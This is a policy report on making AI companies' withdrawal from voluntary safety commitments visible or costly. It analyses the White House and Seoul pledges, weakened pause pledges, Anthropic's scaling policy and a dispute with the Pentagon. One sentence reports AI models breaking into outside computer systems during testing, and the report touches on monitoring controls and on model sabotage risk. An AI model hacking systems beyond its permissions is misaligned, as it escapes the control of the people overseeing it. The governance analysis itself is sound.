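# How to make withdrawal from AI safety commitments costly or visible

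## What AI companies have promised and the ways they leave

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made many public promises about safety. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, let outsiders check the work and, in some cases, stop development if the danger grew too large. Most of these promises are voluntary, and companies can generally drop them without breaking any law. Governments have relied on them anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislatures move slowly, and that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow one standard across countries with different laws.

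In this report, a commitment is a voluntary public statement by a company or a state that it will or will not do a specified thing. Withdrawal means that the commitment stops binding the company, whether the company announces this, rewrites the text or lets it lapse. Breach means failing to do what a commitment still in force requires. Critics can hold a company to its own words after a breach, but not after a withdrawal, because the commitment no longer applies.

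### Five ways out

One current promise can illustrate all five. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that each would, among other things, hire an independent external auditor. In early December they agreed to do so by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The company described below is imaginary.

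An AI company could announce that it no longer considers itself bound by a safety commitment. Its position is then public, and customers, staff and reporters can ask why it left.

A company could weaken its promise by openly rewriting it. A new version might replace the auditor with "external input where appropriate", and a blog post might present the change as an improvement. The company would still be a signatory and have an audit policy, though a weaker one. Several leading developers have retreated from pledges to pause development in this way.

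A company can also make a silent revision, which is a material change that its own account of the update leaves out. For example, the post might mention new examples and clearer headings but not the removal of the auditor. Only a reader who kept the old version and compares the two line by line will notice, so any count of silent revisions depends on someone having kept an archive.

A promise can lapse without the company doing anything. It may have an end date, a condition that ends it, or a single deadline after which nothing specific is due. The auditor promise is close to that last case. The companies set a date for hiring an auditor but, as Stan notes, none for the auditor to finish any work. A company could sign a one-year contract in December, let it run out, and argue that it had met every deadline.

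A company could also breach a commitment while leaving the text on its website. It could hire nobody to do the promised work, or hire an auditor and show the auditor nothing. This is attractive because the company has not formally withdrawn, so it keeps the credit for the promise while saving the expense of fulfilling it.

A company can choose how it leaves a commitment, and the ways of leaving quietly give it much the same freedom as announcing its exit. Penalizing only announced exits will mostly lead companies to leave without announcing it.

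### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first large collective pledge, a set of eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

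The companies stated that they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This is the text's only provision on how the commitments end, and it does not specify whose regulations would count, how much they must cover, or who decides when the condition has been met. The text sets no notice period between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect, and it does not require companies to announce a withdrawal at all.

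The July pledge could also stop applying in a less obvious way, because it covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" moves along with the industry, the pledge doesn't cover the newest model of a company slightly behind the leaders. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best, which closes most of that gap. President Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' pledges.

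Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether the companies kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and scored all 16 companies on every indicator. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

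The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. The weakest area by far was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero.

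A zero means the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a firm may have good reason to keep quiet about how it detects insider threats. Some of the eleven largely do not develop models, so the commitment fitted them badly. The scores do show that at the end of 2024, about seventeen months after the first companies signed, outsiders often could not tell a company that complied in private from one that had quietly stopped. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor or report on the commitments, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. They recommend precise wording that states what evidence would show completion, commitments aimed at the right kind of company, and public verification, such as a report by each signatory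 six months after signing.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second collective pledge at a summit in Seoul. Its entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists three outcomes the companies are to achieve: managing severe risks, staying accountable for doing so, and being open about how they do it. The main practical commitment was that each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

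A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. The developer names a harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the level of capability at which that harm becomes plausible. It then tests new models against that level and says in advance whether reaching it will lead to tighter security, a restricted release, or no release. People in the field call these "if-then" commitments. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these commitments remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law, as California did with its frontier AI law.

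The Seoul signatories went further than their 2023 counterparts by promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The text contains no procedure for withdrawing, and it allows each company to change its approach as the science develops. But the signatories agreed to explain such changes publicly and give their reasons. On that wording, a company that revises its safety framework without a public explanation breaches the Seoul commitments, although the text specifies no consequence for doing so.

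The arrangement is weak because the same company writes the framework, runs the tests, decides whether a model has reached the level it set, and can edit the document whenever it likes. If the level is vague enough, the company may be able to avoid its commitments without editing the document.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached stated danger lines. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the changes to its pause commitments in version 3.0 of its safety framework, and urged Google DeepMind to reverse what they called backsliding.

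The companies can reasonably argue that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, giving up a great deal for little added safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support. According to the Future of Life Institute, this would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and no company commits to moving first. The proposals also don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Such a promise is hard to breach because its conditions may never be met.

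The finding depends on the judgement of seven expert reviewers. They looked at evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June 2026 and sorted under 37 indicators, and gave each company a letter grade in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only the averages, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reports that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers are well known for similar concerns. The French developer Mistral, which finished last, complained that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly.

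These are fair reasons to be wary of the difference between a C and a C+, but they matter much less for the finding on pause pledges. Anyone with both versions of a framework can check whether an unconditional promise became conditional, though calling that change a "moving goalpost", as the reviewers did, involves judgement.

A company can withdraw from a major commitment and still finish first, because it is ranked against companies that promised less. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, unchanged from the previous edition, and the best mark of the nine companies for its safety framework, a B-. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to withdraw from.

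### The White House accord of September 2026

The third collective pledge followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems during testing. President Trump and six executives signed the one-page document at the White House on 29 September 2026. The executives were the heads of Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Press accounts call the document either the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" or the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

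Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through its four points, which the signatories call layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
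4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. There is no promise to pause anything.

The accord contains less about withdrawal than its 2023 predecessor. webindia123's long account of the text, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), includes no end date, notice period, exit procedure or penalty. The accord is stronger in one respect, because its signatories wrote that they were committed to these steps whether or not a law required them, while the 2023 commitments were to end when regulation arrived.

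Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) likewise found no stated consequence for a company that ignores it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), for *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the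 companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. A promise to continue an existing practice is easy to keep, so it doesn't show how a company will behave when keeping it becomes difficult.

Some of the arrangements for carrying out the pact came after it was signed. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead a task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). After the task force met the companies, the White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By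 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The dates are an improvement because, from 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor. A refusal to answer would also be informative. Most of the 2023 commitments couldn't be checked with a yes-or-no question like this. The pledge is still voluntary, though, and a company that answers "no" faces no stated penalty.

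### Visible withdrawal and costly withdrawal

A withdrawal is visible when people outside the company can tell that it has happened, and roughly when. It is costly when the company loses something by leaving that it would have kept by staying. This loss is the exit cost. A withdrawal can be visible but have little exit cost. Four developers weakened their pause pledges visibly enough for a panel to describe the change and for the press to report it, and the known consequence was some bad publicity. An exit cost can also be large only on paper. If a company pledges to forfeit a large sum for breaking its word, but nobody has the access to find out whether it did, the company can break its word and keep the money.

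Other people can penalise a company for withdrawing from a commitment only if they can see the withdrawal, so visibility has to come before almost any penalty they impose. It is also usually easier to arrange. An archive of old versions of the commitments and a few clear deadlines can provide much of that visibility. But being seen to withdraw changes a company's behaviour only if someone who sees it can impose a loss, as when a customer cancels, an investor sells, an employee resigns or a court awards damages. How large that loss must be depends on what the company stands to gain by withdrawing.

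## How large the cost of leaving has to be

A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep a commitment when leaving would cost it at least as much as it would bring in. As a formula, the company stays if

G ≤ pL + F

G is what the company gains by leaving, including whatever it was giving up by keeping its word, such as sales lost to a rival that tests less. The chance that outsiders notice the departure is p, and L is what the company loses if they do. F is anything the company forfeits automatically, without an outsider having to notice or decide on a punishment.

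An imaginary developer has promised not to release any model until an outside auditor has finished testing it. Dropping the promise would let the developer release its next model some months early, which it values at $500 million. If customers and investors found out, their reaction would cost it $1 billion. The table holds the gain at $500 million and varies the other terms. All figures are invented.

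| Situation | p | L | F | pL + F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rarely notice | 0.3 | $1bn | 0 | $300m | Leaves |
| Outsiders usually notice | 0.9 | $1bn | 0 | $900m | Stays |
| Outsiders usually notice but do little | 0.9 | $10m | 0 | $9m | Leaves |
| Outsiders rarely notice, but there is an automatic forfeit | 0.3 | $1bn | $250m | $550m | Stays |

If the developer loses $1 billion when its withdrawal is noticed, raising the probability of notice, p, from 0.3 to 0.9 is enough to keep it in, and its decision changes at 0.5. If the loss, L, is only $10 million, the developer leaves even when its withdrawal is certain to be noticed. The retreat from pause pledges looks much like the second case, since its only known consequence is bad publicity.

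The automatic forfeit, F, applies in full even when outsiders don't notice the departure. If they notice only three departures in ten, a dollar of F deters as much as $3.33 of L, the loss that applies only when a departure is noticed. This is the main advantage of a bond, and a later section covers how to size one.

The value of p also depends on how the developer leaves. Suppose an announced exit is certain to be seen, while a silent revision has a 0.3 chance of being seen. Revising silently lowers the expected cost of leaving from $1 billion to $300 million, which is less than the $500 million the developer gains, so it revises silently. A designer should therefore use the p of the available exit that is least likely to be seen.

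G is the hardest term to estimate, because the company knows its own plans and the designer mostly doesn't. The formula also treats the company as one decision-maker who cares equally about money now and money later. But the gain from an early release arrives within months, while lost trust may take years to reduce revenue, perhaps after the executive who made the decision has left. Both problems are reasons to set the cost of leaving well above the break-even point.

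### Tying hands and sinking costs

A company can spend a lot of money on a commitment without making it any harder to leave. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can make a threat or promise believable. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, typically because their own public will punish them. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilising troops.

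Tying hands changes the decision to leave by raising L or F, whereas sinking costs does not change it directly. If a developer spends $200 million on a secure data centre to show it is serious about protecting its models, that money is gone whether or not it later keeps its promise to protect them.

The spending can still be useful. A developer that planned to drop the promise in a year would be less willing to build the data centre, so outsiders learn something about its intentions. The finished building also makes the promise cheaper to keep, which lowers G. But anyone judging a commitment should ask whether the company would recover each expense, or avoid it, by staying. If not, the expense is evidence of sincerity at signing but does little to restrain the company afterwards.

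Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms and tests all four in experiments. All of them could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when the costs were low.

### A race in which signing is optional and cheating is punished

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens when companies are free to refuse a safety commitment, but those that sign face a penalty for breaking it.

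In one model, two teams race to build a powerful AI system. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The teams also share a small income each round in proportion to their speed. A team that always skips precautions has probability r of losing everything in a disaster. In a simulated population of 100 such teams, teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

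In the main runs, s is 1.5 and the prize is big enough that the income from each round hardly matters. Two careless teams finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r. They would do better being careful if 1.5 × (1 − r) is less than 1, which means r is above about 33%. But a careful team always loses the race to a careless one, so carelessness still spreads when r is below about 78%. (The general limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).) Between 33% and 78% the teams are in a dilemma, because they would all be better off careful but carelessness is the more successful strategy.

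Han and colleagues then let the teams make a deal before the race to take precautions in every round. The deal holds only if both sign. If a team signs and then cheats, either the other team or an outside institution slows it down. A team that punishes the other also loses some of its own speed. Nobody punishes a team that refused to sign.

In the lower part of the dilemma range, the winning strategy was to sign, keep the promise, punish cheats, and race carelessly against anyone who wouldn't sign. Because of that last part, a team gained no speed advantage over such opponents by refusing to sign. At higher levels of risk, teams that took precautions without any deal became the most common. Below 33% risk, most teams declined to sign and raced, which is the better outcome in the model because the teams end up richer. A penalty on all careless teams, whether or not they had signed, often suppressed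 fast development there too, which is the "over-regulation" in the paper's title.

The penalty typically cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful team. In the version with an outside institution, a penalty of 0.5, just enough to cancel the cheat's speed advantage, brought a weaker improvement in the dilemma range. Punishment also worked less well when the punisher lost as much speed as the cheat, and some cheats survived. These results suggest that a sanction should take away more than the cheat gained.

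The model leaves out several problems that designers of real commitments face. There are only two signatories, and other teams always detect cheating (p = 1). Signatories join voluntarily and can break the deal, but they can't withdraw during the race, whereas an AI company today can join or leave as it likes. Disasters harm only the teams that took the risk, so the finding that careless racing is fine at low risk doesn't account for harm to the public. The results are a decent argument for adding sanctions to voluntary pledges, but they don't support pledges without sanctions.

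### The gain from leaving grows as rivals leave

The first table held G fixed at $500 million, but G depends on what other companies do. Suppose four rivals have made the same audit promise as the imaginary developer, and each rival that drops the promise takes $150 million of business from the developer while the developer waits for its auditor. G is then $650 million after one departure, $800 million after two and $950 million after three. With p at 0.9 and L at $1 billion, the developer still keeps its promise after two departures but drops it after the third.

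L may fall at the same time. Customers who want a more careful supplier have fewer to switch to, and a company that leaves fourth attracts less criticism than the one that left first. If each departure reduces L by $100 million, the developer leaves after the second, when it compares $800 million with $720 million. Departures can also raise L if enough customers will pay extra for the last company that still waits for its auditor.

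AI executives reason in much the same way in public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of frontier models, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within hours. But according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He argued that a longer delay would let the Chinese projects pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. On this view, G is modest for a short delay and jumps once the lead is gone. A commitment to a long pause would need a far larger exit cost than a commitment to a short one, or a way of bringing in the Chinese developers.

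### The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks have already been through a cascade of this kind. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative. Its members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025), which held more than 40% of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025).

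Large US banks started to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas drilling. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers were alleging that membership broke antitrust rules. Singapore Law Watch (2025) attributes the early exits to fear of antitrust lawsuits and reports that exits sped up after Trump took office in January. ESG Dive (2025) reports that they spread from the United States to Canada and then beyond.

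The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reported that it issued new guidance in April 2025 that gave banks more flexibility. Banks kept leaving, and in August the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with guidance that any bank could use. In a statement published by UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted it, the alliance still encouraged banks to be "steadfast" about their net-zero commitments. On 3 October 2025 the members voted for the change, and the alliance ceased operations immediately.

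Its sister group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it stopped requiring members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

The press covered the big departures, so they were visible and p was close to 1. But a departing bank had little to lose, and the election had sharply raised the cost of staying. Each exit then made the next one easier to explain. The timing alone doesn't show how much the fear of lawsuits mattered compared with the wider political change, since both hit the same banks in the same months. Singapore's three big banks, which were less exposed to both, were still pursuing their net-zero plans when the alliance closed.

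After leaving the alliance, five of the six major US banks still had their 2050 goals and interim 2030 goals in March 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Wells Fargo had abandoned both. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, thought the remaining targets were too weak to meet global climate goals. For the five banks, leaving was an easy way to reduce legal and political risk while keeping targets they could now revise on their own. Counting the alliance's members would therefore have overstated how much these banks had given up by then, and would not have shown that their remaining targets had become easier to drop.

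### Competition law and joint pledges

Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals that limit what they sell or whom they deal with, and a joint safety pledge can look like such an agreement. The allegations against the banks made membership riskier well before any court had to decide whether they were right, and a bank could remove the risk by resigning. Soy traders in Brazil have also faced antitrust pressure over the Amazon Soy Moratorium, their agreement not to buy soy grown on recently cleared rainforest.

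AI companies' antitrust exposure would depend on what they promise each other. Six developers that agree to each hire their own auditor still compete on price, quality and release dates, but if they agree that none of them will release a stronger model before June, they are restricting output and would be relying on a court to accept safety as the reason. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 mostly contains promises of the first kind, which carry less legal risk. However, a president's encouragement doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law, and a later administration could view the accord differently.

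A joint pledge is stronger if the signatories act together against a company that breaks it, as the teams do in one version of Han and colleagues' model. But competitors who jointly slow down another competitor are doing what antitrust law exists to prevent. It is safer for someone outside the race, such as a regulator or a court, to punish violations, and for each company to make its promise separately. Companies that want a coordinated pause should get legal protection before they sign, because members who discover the legal risk afterwards have a respectable reason to leave.

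### What Anthropic paid to keep two restrictions

In 2026 Anthropic kept a commitment although the US government had threatened it with enormous losses for doing so. Its usage policy for military customers prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used its models.

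According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate surveillance by AI. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

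Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed within days.

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, but the company stood to lose far more. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". A high forecast helped Anthropic's case, although the government did not rebut it. An injunction in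 March suspended most of the measures. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime, and the judge attributed the rise to the injunction.

Anthropic had sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond what the first law allowed. She struck down the designation made under that law and blocked the wider bans, but left the department free to choose another supplier. According to the evidence before her, Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

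On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable given Anthropic's refusal, cited the danger that a constrained model could shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the same court had declined in April to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

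The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Officials already planned to move all classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The company's prospectus for its planned share offering warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

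The threatened losses belong in G in the formula, because giving up the two restrictions was supposed to prevent them. It is hard to say how large G was. Anthropic may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat, or expected to win in court. Lin also read one government filing as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. Anthropic may also have valued very highly what it would lose by giving in. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and it could not have dropped them quietly because the dispute was so widely covered in the press.

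The same company weakened its pledge to pause development, so character alone doesn't explain why it kept the two restrictions. The restrictions were narrow, and anyone who read the contract could tell whether they were still there. Keeping them lost Anthropic one large customer and led to a fight with the government, but the company could still build better models, which a pause would have prevented.

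A government can make keeping a commitment far more expensive than a designer would guess from commercial pressure alone. Suppose officials threaten a company with losses of $3 billion, and outsiders have a 0.9 chance of noticing if it gives in. If the company forfeits nothing automatically, those outsiders must be able to impose losses of more than $3.3 billion to deter it. The White House and Seoul pledges set no penalty.

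## Writing a commitment so that leaving it is a recognisable act

The wording of a commitment largely determines whether outsiders can identify the day a company stopped being bound by it, and the company usually chooses the wording.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best case to study. It was the first of its kind, Anthropic has revised it repeatedly and keeps the old versions online, and people who worked on it have argued in public with people who relied on it.

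### What happened to the pause pledge

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more dangerous. ASL-3 mainly guards against people with modest expertise using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that if its ability to build models outran its safeguards, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces this sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, taking it from an exchange in which an Anthropic researcher used it to rebut a critic.

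A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained an escape clause, a term that lets a party set aside its commitment under stated conditions. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended it to cases where any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

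Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with its main promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed it. Anthropic also stopped specifying safety levels for much more capable future models. It recommended that the whole industry adopt security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, but would not promise to do so alone. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the role of the senior employee who oversees the policy, and the anonymous channel for staff to report violations.

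The new version added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that "are not hard commitments". It also added Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. An outsider must review a Risk Report if it covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The new version also included three promises that depend on what rivals do.

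Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the withdrawal in its announcement: tests had not shown clearly whether models were past the thresholds, politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards at higher levels. The company withdrew openly, and the press reported it as a withdrawal. The smaller revisions before and after it are more useful for learning how to draft commitments.

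### Eight drafting choices

Someone writing a commitment, or judging one, can work through these questions:

1. What act must the company perform, and could an outsider tell whether it did?
2. Against what fixed standard?
3. Until when, at the earliest?
4. Who has to agree to a change?
5. How long before a change takes effect must the company announce it?
6. What must it explain?
7. When may it set the promise aside without withdrawing?
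8. What does it still owe after it leaves?

The promise in version 2.2 to keep risks "below acceptable levels" fails the first test, because outsiders cannot observe an acceptable level of risk. The same policy once contained a promise to test models every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, kept on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. It could report a three-day breach only because the promise was precise. Some of the non-binding Roadmap goals are also more precise than the old binding pledge on acceptable risk. One from February, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), required an internal method for finding ways around the weapons filters to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme by 1 January 2027. Anthropic judged the result itself and declared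 the goal met in October.

A commitment to a checkable act is little use if the company can change the standard. After the late tests, Anthropic changed the interval to six months, saying that haste had lowered their quality. A more serious case is the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models able to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it obliged the company to prepare a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic had published a report on sabotage risk anyway, and the rewrite had been under way for a year, so the timing may be innocent. Still, a threshold doesn't restrain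 a company much if the company can redraw it as its models approach it. A drafter can put thresholds in a dated annex and apply to each model the annex that was in force when its training began. Version 3.0 does have one decent fixed baseline, a promise to keep filters at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed under ASL-3.

Anthropic's policy has no minimum term. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed 3.0 within about three months, and version 3.4 followed in July. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Some of the changes tightened the policy. A minimum term could still allow those, since it should only stop the company from weakening a duty before a given date. An AI developer probably can't sensibly promise much more than a year ahead.

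Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting Anthropic's trust, a body that helps choose the board, but it doesn't need the trust's consent. A change that weakens the commitment should require approval from someone who gains nothing from an earlier release.

Anthropic must publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy "prior to or on its effective date", so the notice period can be zero. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first declared that it met ASL-3. The company argued that such insiders did not much affect the relevant risks. States commonly give each other months of notice before leaving a treaty. With ninety days' notice, outside experts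 could have tested Anthropic's argument before the change took effect.

The table gives weak and strong wording for two of the choices. The wording is invented.

| Choice | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable act | "We will rigorously test our most capable models for biological risks." | "At least seven days before customers can use a new model, we will publish its results on every test in Annex A, as dated 1 December 2026." |
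| Notice | "We may update this policy as the science develops and will post the latest version." | "A change that removes or weakens a duty takes effect 90 days after we publish it. It does not apply to any model already in training." |

Sixth, a good clause would require the company to list every duty it has removed or weakened, with a reason for each. The Seoul signatories, including Anthropic, agreed to explain changes publicly, but an explanation can leave out an important change. The change log for version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy lists eleven notable changes, but not the wider escape clause. Unless Anthropic pointed it out elsewhere, that was a silent revision. For version 2.1, the company's web page mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Readers had to open the log inside the policy to learn that this replaced an older, firmer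 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. The log's entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link, and in May 2026 the page offered marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for that one.

An escape clause, the seventh choice, is hard enough to get right that it has its own part below.

Some duties should outlast the commitment. Models the company trained under the old terms could keep the old safeguards, a reviewer already at work could finish and publish, and the company could stay bound to keep its old texts online. Protection for staff who speak up should also last. Version 3.0 contains a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns, but the board can amend that document, so employees would be safer with the same promise in a signed contract.

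### The case against rigid commitments

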